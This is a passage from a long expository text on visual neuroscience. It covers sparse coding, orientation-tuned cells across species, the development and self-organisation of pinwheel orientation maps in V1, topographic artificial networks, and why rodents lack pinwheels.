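The result is the same wave multiplied by P(k), the power at that frequency. The components are therefore waves that span the whole patch, coarsest first, although the borders of a small patch distort them somewhat.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 pixel patches of natural images. The great majority resembled no known receptive field in the cortex. Noise with the same power spectrum as natural images but no edges yielded components that looked identical.

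The alternative they proposed was sparse coding. It describes a patch I as a sum of filters φ_i, which stay the same from picture to picture, multiplied by activities a_i, which change with each picture. The aim is to describe every patch accurately with only a few active units. This gives the cost

E = Σ_x,y [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, λ sets the balance between them and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field mainly used S(u) = log(1 + u²), but |u|, the L1 penalty of the older sparse autoencoders, gave similar results. With σ = 1, the activities (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) have equal total power, but the log penalty sums to about 1.10 for the first pair and 1.39 for the second, so it favours concentrating the activity in one unit.

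Training alternates between activities and filters. With the filters fixed, the activities for each picture follow the slope of E downwards until they settle:

da_i/dt ∝ b_i − Σ_j G_ij a_j − (λ/σ) S′(a_i / σ)

Here b_i measures how well filter i matches the picture and G_ij how much filters i and j overlap (λ absorbs a constant factor). A good match excites a unit, units with overlapping filters suppress one another, and the last term pushes every activity towards zero. Then the filters change a little:

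Δφ_i(x, y) = η ⟨a_i [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

Î is the reconstruction, η is a small step size, and the angle brackets denote an average over a batch of pictures. Each update thus adds to a filter some of what the reconstruction missed while that filter's unit was active. The algorithm also rescales the filters to keep the variance of activity equal across units. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty just by making the filters larger and the activities smaller.

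Olshausen and Field ran the procedure on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest, after roughly levelling the power spectrum so that coarse patterns wouldn't dominate the error. The 192 filters began as random patterns and stabilised after about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all of them became small edge filters, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. They were a little stubbier than receptive fields in V1, averaging 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times in V1.

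Sparse coding learns different features from different input. When the training images consisted of a few independently lit pixels, the filters became single pixels, and when the images were sums of a few gratings, the filters became gratings. The features also depend on the objective, since principal components analysis of natural images produces waves instead of edge detectors. A different objective may also explain why the retina, which receives the same scenes, has mostly round receptive fields. Tesileanu and colleagues review work that derives those fields by maximising the information a limited number of noisy cells can transmit.

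When a convolutional network learns to classify photographs, its first-layer filters typically become tuned to edge angle, as Antinucci and Hindges (2018) note in passing in *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates*. This happens without a reconstruction error or sparsity penalty in the objective, so several quite different objectives evidently favour edge filters when the input is natural images. But this case is only partly independent, because the design of a convolutional network already confines each filter to a small window, and training has to supply only the orientation. Language models are trained on text, which contains no edges, and they learn other features, such as periodic codes for numbers.

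### Edge-tuned cells across animals

Physiologists use two common measures of how sharply a cell is tuned. One, the orientation selectivity index (OSI), compares the response at the preferred angle with the response at right angles to it:

OSI = (R_pref − R_orth) / (R_pref + R_orth)

The other uses the responses at all the angles tested:

L = |Σ_k R(θ_k) e^(2iθ_k)| / Σ_k R(θ_k)

OSI and L are both 0 for a cell that responds equally to every angle and 1 for a cell that responds to only one, but they can differ for cells between these extremes. A cell whose response is 1 + cos 2θ has an OSI of 1 and an L of 0.5, so figures from studies that use different measures aren't always comparable.

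Most entries in the table come from Antinucci and Hindges' survey of the retina. The ferret's value comes from the control animals in Griswold and Van Hooser's *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* (2025), and the fly's entry comes from *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* (2022).

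| Animal | Recording site | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | T4 and T5 cells of the visual system | Direction of motion, in six groups |
| Zebrafish | Retina | About 10% of output cells, all angles |
| Pigeon | Retina | Horizontal edges; one published cell ignored vertical bars entirely |
| Turtle | Retina | Edge-tuned cells present (none found in the visual cortex) |
| Rabbit | Retina | 11% of output cells in an early study, horizontal or vertical only |
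| Mouse | Retina | 14.5% of output cells in one study, all angles |
| Cat | Retina | 60–70% of output cells, as a bias towards one angle |
| Macaque | Retina | Edge-tuned cells present, all angles |
| Ferret | V1 | Average L of 0.42 |

The percentage of cells tuned to edges depends on which cells researchers count. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (Vita, Orsi and colleagues, 2024) reports edge tuning in about 30% of the cells in one layer of the mouse retina, but that layer contains local neurons called amacrine cells as well as output cells. In a separate set of recordings from output cells alone, 4,413 of 26,372 cells (about 17%) were tuned to edges.

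The fly is the weakest case. T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion, and a cell that prefers upward motion will respond more to a horizontal bar sweeping up and down than to a vertical bar sweeping sideways. A test with moving bars can therefore make it appear tuned to edges. Antinucci and Hindges list insects among the animals with edge-tuned cells, but T4 and T5 themselves are more like motion-sensitive cells in the mouse retina. In both animals, the cells' preferred directions match the patterns of motion that the animal's own movement creates, which the 2022 study describes as convergent evolution.

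Cells with very similar edge tuning can get it from different mechanisms. Mice and rabbits both have retinal output cells that respond most strongly to horizontal edges and have horizontally elongated branches. Blocking one kind of inhibition abolishes the tuning in rabbits, but in mice the tuning survives when experimenters block all the inhibition these cells receive, so it probably comes from the shape of the cell. Other mouse cells get their tuning through electrical connections with elongated amacrine cells.

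We can't tell from the survey how often edge tuning arose independently, because all the vertebrates in it inherited a retina from a common ancestor, and that retina may already have had edge-tuned cells. *Neural Mechanisms Generating Orientation Selectivity in the Retina* (2016) reports edge tuning in zebrafish larvae just four days after fertilisation, in cells only one or two connections away from the photoreceptors. Experimenters have to change what an animal sees to separate the effects of visual input from those of inheritance.

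### Visual input to auditory cortex

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, sent visual signals to a part of the cortex that normally handles sound. They operated on ferrets one day after birth, cutting off the auditory input to the thalamus and destroying the superior colliculus, one of the retina's usual targets. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which relayed their signals to the primary auditory cortex through its usual connections.

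In the adult animals, cells in the rewired auditory cortex were tuned to edges as sharply as V1 cells in normal ferrets. Their tuning to direction of motion was also indistinguishable, and they fired at similar rates. The layout matched less well. The rewired cortex had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in V1, and the areas tuned to a single angle were larger and less regularly spaced. Long-range connections within the rewired cortex were patchier than in normal auditory cortex but less regular than in V1. The ferrets also seem to have used the signals for sight. Mriganka Sur told MIT News that they responded to visual input in the auditory cortex as light, not sound.

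Edge tuning in the cortex therefore doesn't require an inherited plan specific to V1. Inheritance could still matter, because auditory and visual cortex may share inherited rules for wiring and learning. The signals from the retina might also carry some tuning already. Most output cells in the cat's retina are biased towards one angle, and if the ferret's are too, the cortex may only have to amplify that bias.

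### Rearing in the dark and with stripes

Cats and ferrets have edge-tuned cells in V1 when their eyes open. Ferrets develop these cells even if they have lived in darkness since before light through their closed lids could drive any response. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* (Roy, Christie and colleagues, 2018) reviews this evidence and also reports edge tuning in macaques at birth. In cats, maps of preferred angle are present by two weeks of age and develop identically until nearly three weeks whether or not the eyes are open, according to *The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns* (1998). Experience later sharpens the tuning, and prolonged deprivation degrades it.

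Darkness has a much greater effect on other kinds of tuning. *The development of direction selectivity in ferret visual cortex* (2006) showed that ferrets have no tuning to direction of motion when their eyes open, and never develop it without early vision. Three to six hours of moving patterns are enough to start it, but flashing a stationary pattern doesn't. Mice develop direction tuning in V1 without any vision, according to *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain* (2020), so the ferret result doesn't hold for all mammals. The role of vision also depends on cell type. Inhibitory cells in ferret V1 become edge-tuned only after the eyes open, according to *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* (2022). After four to seven days of sight, their average OSI was 0.54, and longer experience didn't raise it.

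Premature vision also has little effect on edge tuning. Griswold and Van Hooser opened ferrets' eyes at 25 days, at least five days before they would normally open, and recorded from V1 about a month later. In cells driven by an early-opened eye, the average L rose from 0.42 to just over 0.5. Other changes were larger. Many cells responded unusually strongly to slowly changing patterns, and spontaneous firing increased greatly.

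In stripe rearing, kittens have their eyes open but see edges at mainly one angle, because they live in a striped chamber or wear goggles that filter out most other angles. Some early studies found no cells that preferred the missing angles, while others found no effect. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, suggest that the method, the animals' age and biased sampling may explain the disagreement. Later studies that imaged large areas of V1 found that cells preferring the experienced angle take up more of the cortex, but estimates of the increase range from about 60% to a factor of three to six. Sasaki, Kimura and colleagues (2015), in *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, found that goggles also sharpen the tuning of cells that prefer the experienced angle and broaden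 the tuning of the others. Stripe rearing therefore changes how many cells prefer each angle and how sharply they are tuned, but the cortex has edge-tuned cells even without it.

Sparse coding predicts most of this. Hunt and colleagues filtered photographs to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing, such as rearing with stripes, a covered eye or a squint, and trained three different sparse models on them. All three reproduced the changes that experimenters had seen in cats. With striped input, for example, more units preferred the angle of the stripes and more responded to both eyes. But the models began from random filters, so they explain the outcome of development better than its course.

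V1 activity in ferrets becomes less sparse as they mature, which seems to contradict sparse coding. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (2013) shows that a model's activity can do the same while it learns a sparse code. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the cortex optimises the sparse coding objective. Hunt and colleagues propose a harder test, in which animals would be raised with visual noise sparser than natural scenes. This should produce small, spot-like receptive fields instead of edge detectors. If V1 cells still became edge detectors, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they learn a sparse code for the animal's own visual input.

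### Learning before the eyes open

Miller (1999) concluded that if the cortex learns its initial edge tuning from activity, that activity must be spontaneous, because it can't come from sight. The immature retina generates suitable activity in bursts that spread from each output cell to its neighbours. These bursts, called retinal waves, travel through the thalamus to V1.

A wave could make a neuron selective for edges because its front acts as a crude edge, with cells along it firing together while those ahead are still silent. Suppose a V1 neuron starts with weak connections from a roundish patch of thalamic cells, and that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends fire together (Hebbian learning). By chance, the inputs along one line will be slightly stronger than the rest. A front at that angle activates them all at once and makes the neuron fire, which strengthens them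 further. If the neuron's total input is limited, connections off the line weaken. The neuron eventually draws its input from a narrow strip, and when the eyes open it responds best to real edges at the same angle.

Some evidence supports this account. Disrupting the waves makes the connections from thalamus to cortex less precise, according to *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, and spontaneous activity in ferret V1 before eye opening partly predicts the adult map. But the waves in the two eyes are largely independent, so a neuron that learned from both should often prefer a different angle through each eye. In cats, the two eyes' maps instead match well soon after the eyes open. *A model for the development of binocular congruence in primary visual cortex* (2022) describes this match as still only partly explained.

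Neural tuning may also depend on activity that carries no information about edges or motion. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which young ferrets developed direction tuning after a few hours of unpatterned light stimulation applied directly to the cortex. The stimulation had no direction to learn from, so the preferences must already have been latent in the circuit. Activity seems to matter even less in the mouse retina. Vita and colleagues found nearly identical edge tuning in normal mice, mice raised in the dark, and mutants whose early waves are greatly reduced. These cells presumably develop largely under genetic control.

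Input statistics can still matter, because natural selection can respond to them too. As Roy and colleagues point out, the images typical of a given way of life have probably changed little in hundreds of millions of years, so evolution could have built in detectors that an individual would otherwise have to learn. The bias in V1 toward horizontal and vertical edges may be an example. These edges are especially common in natural scenes, and more V1 cells prefer them than prefer oblique edges. Young ferrets don't seem to acquire this bias by looking around, since it shrinks after their eyes open and is stronger in ferrets raised in the dark than in those that can see.

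## How wiring arranges edge-tuned cells into pinwheels, in cortex and in artificial networks

Input statistics help explain why V1 cells respond to edges, but not where in V1 the cells for each angle are located. Cats and squirrels see the same kinds of edges, but only cats have pinwheels. Most explanations of the pinwheel layout start from the connections between cells, particularly how their effect changes with distance across the cortex.

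### Imaging an orientation map

Active cortex reflects light slightly differently from inactive cortex, so a camera above the exposed brain can record which parts of V1 respond to a stimulus. Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf (2008), in *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development*, describe how experimenters turn such recordings into a map. They show the animal gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, at several angles θ_k. For each angle they record the activity E_k(x) at every place x on the cortex, and then compute

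z(x) = Σ_k E_k(x) e^(2iθ_k)

The preferred angle at x is half the argument of the complex number z, and the magnitude of z measures how selective the response is there. The 2 in the exponent makes 0 and 180 degrees count as the same angle.

Suppose a patch of cortex responds to gratings at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees with strengths 2, 3, 2 and 1. Then z = 2 + 3i − 2 − i = 2i, which has an argument of 90 degrees. The preferred angle is half the argument, so the patch prefers 45 degrees. If all four responses were equal, z would be zero and the patch would have no preferred angle.

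In animals with orientation maps, the preferred angle changes smoothly everywhere except at the pinwheel centres, where z is zero because cells for every angle lie close together and their contributions cancel. The preferred angle rises by 180 degrees on a small clockwise circuit around some centres and falls by 180 degrees around others. Pinwheels where it changes by 360 degrees are mathematically possible, but experimenters haven't seen any. Areas that prefer the same angle recur at a typical distance, the column spacing Λ, which is usually around a millimetre, but the pattern never repeats exactly.

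### How a map can organise itself

A map like this can form without being specified in advance. Suppose each patch of V1 starts with a weak, random preference, and cells excite their near neighbours but inhibit cells somewhat further away. If one patch slightly prefers vertical edges, a vertical edge will make it fire and excite the cells around it. Those cells then strengthen their own inputs for vertical edges through the Hebbian learning described earlier. The patch also inhibits cells further out, so they learn little about vertical edges and drift towards other angles.

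Excitation between neighbours therefore smooths away very fine variation in preferred angle, while inhibition breaks up very large areas with a single preference. Variation at an intermediate distance grows fastest. Kaschube and colleagues describe the early stage with a standard equation for pattern formation:

∂z/∂t = [r − (k_c² + ∇²)²] z + (terms that limit growth)

Any starting pattern is a sum of waves across the cortex. For a wave with wave number k (2π divided by its wavelength), ∇² simply multiplies z by −k², so the wave grows at the rate

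r − (k_c² − k²)²

With k_c = 1 and r = 0.1, a wave with k = 1 grows at a rate of 0.1. Waves with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 shrink, at rates of about 0.46 and 1.46. After a while only waves with k close to k_c remain, so the column spacing is Λ = 2π/k_c. The reach of the excitation and inhibition sets this distance, which was not present in the random starting preferences.

Whether the map has pinwheels depends on how many waves survive. With a single wave, z = e^(ikx), the preferred angle is kx/2, which increases steadily in one direction, so V1 would have stripes and no pinwheels. The terms that limit growth decide which combination of waves is stable. In the model of Kaschube and colleagues, these terms include interactions over a long range σ, based on fibres that run several millimetres through V1 and mainly link areas with similar preferred angles. If these interactions dominate, the stable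 maps combine about 2πσ/Λ waves running in different directions, and are irregular and full of pinwheels. In rival models, pinwheels gradually annihilate one another or settle into a repeating grid.

Mulholland, Kaschube and Smith (2024), in *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks*, tested the first part of this account in ferrets 23 to 29 days old, a few days before their eyes open. They made V1 cells sensitive to light and shone light evenly over the cortex. Regularly spaced active patches appeared, about 0.82 mm apart. If the pattern came from the input, the even light should have produced even activity. The arrangement of the patches also changed from one trial to the next, whereas a fixed scaffold of connections would have favoured the same few arrangements each time.

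When the light had a pattern with roughly the natural spacing, the average response resembled it, with a correlation of 0.42, although single responses were much noisier. Patterns with other spacings produced activity with a spacing between the light's and the cortex's own. Experiments with drugs that blocked either the input to the cortex or the synapses within it also suggested that the cortex's own circuits were the source.

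These patches are brief bursts of activity, not a permanent map. But they look much like the spontaneous activity at that age. That activity partly predicts the adult map, so the same circuits probably help to form the map.

### Counting pinwheels

The number of pinwheels per square millimetre varies a great deal between species, partly because their column spacings differ. Pinwheel density corrects for this by counting the pinwheels in an area of Λ²:

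ρ = (pinwheels per mm²) × Λ²

*Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* gives cats a column spacing of 1.10 mm and a density of 3.09, which works out to 3.09/1.10², or about 2.55 pinwheels per square millimetre. Stretching a cat's whole map to twice its width and height would reduce this to 0.64 but make Λ² four times as large, so ρ would still be 3.09.

Kaschube and colleagues derived the value that their model predicts. A pinwheel lies wherever the real part R and the imaginary part I of z are both zero. To find how many such points to expect in a unit of area, multiply the probability density of R = I = 0 by the average size of

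J = (∂R/∂x)(∂I/∂y) − (∂R/∂y)(∂I/∂x)

which converts a density of values into a density of places. Choose units in which Λ = 1 and R and I each have a variance of 1. With many waves, R and I behave like independent Gaussian variables, and the probability density at zero is 1/(2π). Each slope has a variance of k²/2 = (2π)²/2 = 2π². If the directions of the waves balance out, the average size of J is also 2π², so

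ρ = (1/2π) × 2π² = π

The number of waves doesn't have to be huge. In simulations with 8 to 15 waves, average densities lay between 2.9 and 3.2.

Kaschube and colleagues (2010) compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates), and found pinwheel densities close to π in all three. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same recordings and added data from cats in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*.

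| Animal | Recordings | Pinwheel density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Ferret raised in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |

Only the ferrets raised in the dark had a pinwheel density clearly different from π. The species also matched in finer details, such as the average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour, about 0.36Λ.

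These animals probably didn't inherit the layout from a common ancestor. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, point out that their lineages separated more than 65 million years ago and that the ancestor had a very small neocortex. The tenrec, a living mammal with a neocortex of about that size, has only 2 mm² of visual cortex. An area of Λ² measures 0.4 to 1.4 mm² in the species with maps, so the ancestor would have had room for at most five such areas. The layout also seems to have recurred even though the species compute edge angle differently. Cats have edge-tuned cells in the layer of V1 that receives input from the thalamus, whereas tree shrews compute edge angle only in later layers.

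However, the value π is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The calculation above uses the fact that the map is a sum of many waves with the same wavelength, but not the long-range interactions that make such a map stable. Any random sum of such waves would also have a density of π. Afgoustidis (2015), in *Monochromaticity of Orientation Maps in V1 Implies Minimum Variance for Hypercolumn Size*, notes that random maps of this general kind describe the first stage of development well.

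Real maps mix wavelengths, and that is what rescues the argument. For a random map with mixed wavelengths, the density is

ρ = π ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩²

where the angle brackets are averages over the waves, weighted by their power, and Λ is 2π/⟨k⟩. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the density can only go up. If the wave numbers have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, it is 1.04π, or 3.27. Keil and Wolf report that the pinwheels in real maps are arranged differently from those in random maps with the same spatial correlations. Something must be keeping the density down, and long-range interactions are a good candidate. But the derivation of π holds only for maps close to the point where a pattern first forms, and Kaschube and colleagues leave the behaviour further from that point to numerical work.

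### Does the density depend on size?

Meng, Tanaka and Poon challenged the 2010 comparison in a comment, conjecturing that pinwheel density scales with body and brain size. If they were right, the agreement on π would be a coincidence of which species the team had sampled. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012), in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"*, replied that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and didn't support the conjecture. They think size constrains how V1 circuits evolve but doesn't determine their layout.

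The averages in the table rise by only about 5% from the tree shrew to the much larger cat, and the intervals overlap. Evidence from the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, favours the reply. It has only 48 mm² of V1, but Schmidt and Wolf (2021), in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?*, report that its pinwheel density is also near π and that its columns are wider than its small cortex would suggest. The tammar wallaby has a lower average density of 2.62, so π may not hold for every mammal with pinwheels. But the wallaby is no smaller than a cat, so its low density doesn't follow the trend that Meng and colleagues proposed.

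### Could random wiring from the retina do as well?

A different explanation traces the map to how cells are arranged in the retina. Some of the retina's output cells, called ON cells, respond when the centre of their receptive field gets brighter, and others, called OFF cells, respond when it gets darker. Suppose a V1 cell receives most of its input from one ON cell and a neighbouring OFF cell. It will respond best to an edge that runs between them, with the bright side on the ON cell and the dark side on the OFF cell, so its preferred angle is perpendicular to the line that joins them. On this account, the map arises simply because V1 cells sample whichever retinal cells are nearby.

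This can produce a repeating map if the ON cells and the OFF cells each form a hexagonal grid and one grid is slightly rotated. The two grids create a moiré pattern, like two overlaid fences, in which the direction from an ON cell to the nearest OFF cell changes gradually and then repeats. If both grids have spacing r and the angle between them is α, the column spacing is

Λ = (√3/2) × r / (2 sin(α/2))

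With r = 170 micrometres and α = 7 degrees, it comes to about 1.2 mm. In this model, a preferred angle depends on a handful of cells, whereas the long-range model involves interactions among millions.

Schottdorf and colleagues calculated that perfect grids give a pinwheel density of 2√3, or about 3.46, just above the highest limit in the table, 3.42. But real retinas are irregular, and perfect grids produce a perfectly regular array of pinwheels, which no real map has. Randomly shifting the positions of the retinal cells raised the density further, and with large shifts the map no longer had a typical column spacing. The team then used a more realistic model of the cat's retina, one without long-range order. The resulting map had no typical spacing until they filtered it to impose one, and even then the density was too high with every plausible filter.

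Random wiring fails here on more than one measure, although several members of the team had also developed the long-range model and so weren't neutral. Random wiring may still be part of the explanation. Schmidt and Wolf describe a study of tree shrews in which the arrangement of ON and OFF inputs predicted the preferred angles in V1. Together with the ferret experiments, this suggests that the inputs can bias which patch prefers which angle, while circuits in the cortex set the spacing.

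### Short wires and even coverage

Neither account explains why a brain would benefit from a map. The usual answer is that a map saves wiring. Suppose each V1 cell needs connections to a fixed number of cells whose preferred angle is within 15 degrees of its own. In a smooth map, nearly all of a cell's close neighbours qualify, except near the pinwheel centres. In a salt-and-pepper layout only one in six does, so the cell has to connect across an area six times as large, and its connections are on average about 2.4 times (√6) as long.

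If this were the only consideration, V1 could simply put all the cells for vertical edges at one end and all those for horizontal edges at the other. But then the animal would see vertical edges in only part of its visual field. V1 also has to cover every combination of angle and position. The elastic-net model, a standard way to study the compromise, treats the map as a sheet that folds through the space of all possible edges. It minimises

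F = σ²C + R

where C is large if some combinations of angle and position have no well-matched cell, and R is large if neighbouring cells differ. R is a stand-in for the length of the wiring. (Here σ sets how broadly the sheet responds to each stimulus.)

Keil and Wolf worked out which maps minimise F. In previously studied versions, these were either stripes without pinwheels or regular grids of pinwheels. Irregular maps with realistic densities appeared only at an extreme setting, with very long-range interactions and a highly unusual mixture of stimuli. At that setting, the map was stabilised by suppression between distant cells rather than by the trade-off between coverage and continuity. This casts doubt on the trade-off as a complete explanation, although many earlier simulations had seemed to reproduce real maps.

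Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, offer another defense of the wiring account. They estimate that every species with a map has about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel, and argue that economical wiring fixes the number of neurons in each repeating unit of the map. That would explain why sparsely packed cortex has widely spaced pinwheels. But a constant number of neurons per pinwheel doesn't by itself give a density of π pinwheels per Λ². An area of Λ² must also contain about 94,000 neurons in every species, and that number still needs an explanation.

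Both kinds of explanation can be true. Natural selection may have favoured circuits that group similar cells because grouping saves wire, while long-range interactions in those circuits determine the statistics of the pinwheels.

### Giving artificial units a position

As noted earlier, units in most artificial networks have no positions until a researcher assigns them. To see why, take one layer of units followed by a second set of weights:

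y = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b)

Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a different order. Then

(W₂Pᵀ) max(0, PW₁x + Pb)

gives exactly the same y for every input. A drawing of the network could show the units for vertical edges side by side or scattered at random, and the computation wouldn't change. Even in a convolutional network, with its built-in retinotopy, the different filters at each position have no order among themselves.

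Researchers can assign positions after training, by rearranging the finished units. *TopoNets* (2025) describes the alternative, which is to fix the positions first and add a spatial term to the training objective:

L = L_task + Σ_k α_k S_k

A typical spatial term for layer k is

S_k = ½ [1 − corr(r_ij, 1/d_ij)]

where r_ij is the correlation between the responses of units i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and corr is taken over pairs of units. S_k is low if close units respond alike and distant ones don't. The units can't move, so training has to reduce S_k by changing what they respond to. The weight α_k sets how much this matters compared with the task.

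Margalit and colleagues trained image networks with such a spatial term in 2024. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) applies their method to ResNet18, a convolutional network, and reports pinwheels in its early parts. *TDSNNs* (2025) uses networks whose units send discrete pulses, as neurons do. When these networks were trained with a spatial term, their maps of preferred angle, colour and stripe width were smoother than those of the same kind of network trained on the task alone.

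The method also works for motion. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) models MT, a part of the primate cortex that analyses movement, and finds pinwheels around which the preferred direction runs through all 360 degrees. The researchers blurred the map before counting pinwheels, to imitate the camera used on real brains. That complicates the result, because blurring random preferences also produces pinwheels. It is more informative that a moderate spatial term removed many of the pinwheels and left broad, smooth areas.

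Similar neighbours are expected in all of these networks because the objective rewards them directly. The pinwheels are more informative because the objective has no term for them. They show that a visual task plus a preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce the layout, but not that the cortex produces it that way. Agreement on the pinwheel density of π would be a stricter test than the presence of pinwheels.

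The spatial term can reduce performance. *TopoLM* (2024) adds one to a language model, which learns to predict the next word. The final task loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the spatial term. The model was therefore as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 21.7 equally likely words instead of 19.4. But the size of the reduction depends on the method. *TopoNets*, whose spatial term is inspired by how developing brains prune their connections, reports better accuracy on ImageNet than earlier topographic models with a similar degree of spatial order.

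*Beyond topography* (2025) found that spatial constraints during the training of small image networks made neighbouring units more alike and could also strengthen tuning to edge angle. According to the paper's title, the constraints also improve robustness. Any such gain comes from steering training towards different weights. The units' positions have no effect of their own after training, since shuffling the units while keeping their connections would leave the network exactly as robust.

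Positions do matter in a model when excitation spreads through space. In the microstimulation study, researchers wanted to predict what happens when an electrode excites a patch of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. An ordinary network has no patches to excite, because its units have no neighbours. The researchers used a model whose units lie on a sheet, and chose the placement of the 64 electrodes on it that best matched the model's responses to thousands of images with those recorded in the monkey.

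### Do pinwheels help an animal see?

The strongest recent claim that artificial networks develop pinwheels comes from *Emergent Orientation Maps* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Its model of V1 has 4,900 excitatory and 1,225 inhibitory neurons that fire discrete pulses. Each excitatory neuron receives input from a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in natural images, and connections change by Hebbian-like rules. When the patches of neighbouring neurons overlapped by 9 pixels, the model developed a salt-and-pepper layout, and with more overlap it developed pinwheels. Under these rules, neighbours that receive nearly the same input come to respond most to similar angles. In the macaque version, pinwheel density was 3.18, reasonably close to the 3.33 that Wang and colleagues give for real macaques.

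They conclude that pinwheels code images more efficiently. The version with pinwheels had sparser activity, scoring 0.74 on their index against 0.25 for the salt-and-pepper version, and its neurons responded more consistently to noisy images. It also had a higher "information-cost efficiency", which they define as H/C, where

H = −Σ_k P_k log P_k and C = Σ_i,j 1/W_ij

W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and P_k is the share of connections whose strength falls in the k-th narrow range. Wang and colleagues call C the wiring cost, but it does not include distance. Two connections of strength 0.5 give a C of 4 whatever their length, while connections of 0.1 and 0.9 give about 11.1. Doubling every strength would halve C. H measures how varied the connection strengths are, not how much information the neurons' activity carries about an image.

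A deeper problem with the comparison is that neurons' positions no longer enter the model's equations after training. One could scatter the pinwheel network's neurons at random, keep every connection, and get the same sparseness, consistency and H/C. The resulting salt-and-pepper layout would have all the supposed advantages of pinwheels. The study compares networks that received different inputs and learned different connections, so it shows that more overlap between inputs can go with sparser and more reliable responses, but not that the layout causes them.

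Squirrels are a good test of the claim because they see well without pinwheels. In the anatomical figures that Wang and colleagues collected, V1 cells for the centre of gaze have receptive fields about 2 degrees wide in both the grey squirrel and the tree shrew, compared with 3 degrees in the ferret, yet tree shrews and ferrets both have pinwheels. Schmidt and Wolf find more generally that the layout doesn't follow visual acuity across species. *On the dynamics of cortical development* cites earlier doubts that the pattern has any function, since species with little sign of it have no apparent visual deficit.

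Squirrels have no apparent visual deficit, but pinwheels might still help them see slightly better, perhaps in poor light. Squirrels and tree shrews also differ in far more than how their edge-tuned cells are arranged, which limits the comparison. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with pinwheels greatly improving vision, and it is entirely compatible with pinwheels shortening the wiring. A squirrel could see just as well with longer connections, or its cells could depend less on partners with similar tuning, in which case scattering them would add little wire. Schmidt and Wolf call for experiments on the connections within rodent cortex, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

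## Why rodents lack pinwheels: cell numbers, retinal sampling, ancestry and way of life

Researchers have found pinwheels in every kind of mammal whose V1 they have imaged, except rodents and rabbits. Each of the obvious explanations (poor eyesight, a small brain and an undemanding way of life) fails for at least one of four animals.

The grey squirrel is a rodent with sharp sight and a well-differentiated V1, yet its edge-tuned cells are as scattered as a mouse's. The agouti, a large, day-active rodent, has about 320 mm² of V1, nearly as much as a cat. Ferreiro, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial clustering of orientation preference in primary visual cortex*, recorded from its neurons with electrodes and imaged the surface of V1. Cells with different preferred angles were intermixed, and gratings activated the imaged area evenly instead of in patches.

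The mouse lemur weighs about 60 grams and is one of the smallest living primates. Ho, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Orientation Preference Maps in Microcebus murinus Reveal Size-Invariant Design Principles*, found clear pinwheels in its V1, which covers only 49 mm². They also trained lemurs to tell visual patterns apart and found that they could make out gratings of up to about 3 cycles per degree of visual angle. This is close to the grey squirrel's limit, although only the lemur has pinwheels. The tammar wallaby, a small kangaroo, also has pinwheels, even though marsupials split from the lineage of cats, primates and rodents about 160 million years ago.

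Ibbotson and Jung point out that diet and time of activity don't explain the difference either. Most primates eat fruit and have pinwheels, while a carnivorous rodent has none. Pinwheels are found in cats, which are active mainly at night, but not in squirrels, which are active by day. Forward-facing eyes distinguish cats and primates from rodents, but they don't seem to be necessary for pinwheels. According to Schmidt and Wolf, ferrets and tree shrews have pinwheels even though their eyes point further sideways than those of mice.

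### Too few neurons for a map

A map may need a minimum amount of cortex. The macaque has about 22 times as much V1 as the mouse lemur. If the lemur's map were a scaled-down macaque map, its column spacing would be the macaque's 0.70 mm divided by √22, or about 0.15 mm, but Ho and colleagues measured 0.54 mm. The lemur has room for its roughly 550 pinwheels per hemisphere only because V1 takes up 21% of its cortex, compared with 10% in macaques and 3% in humans.

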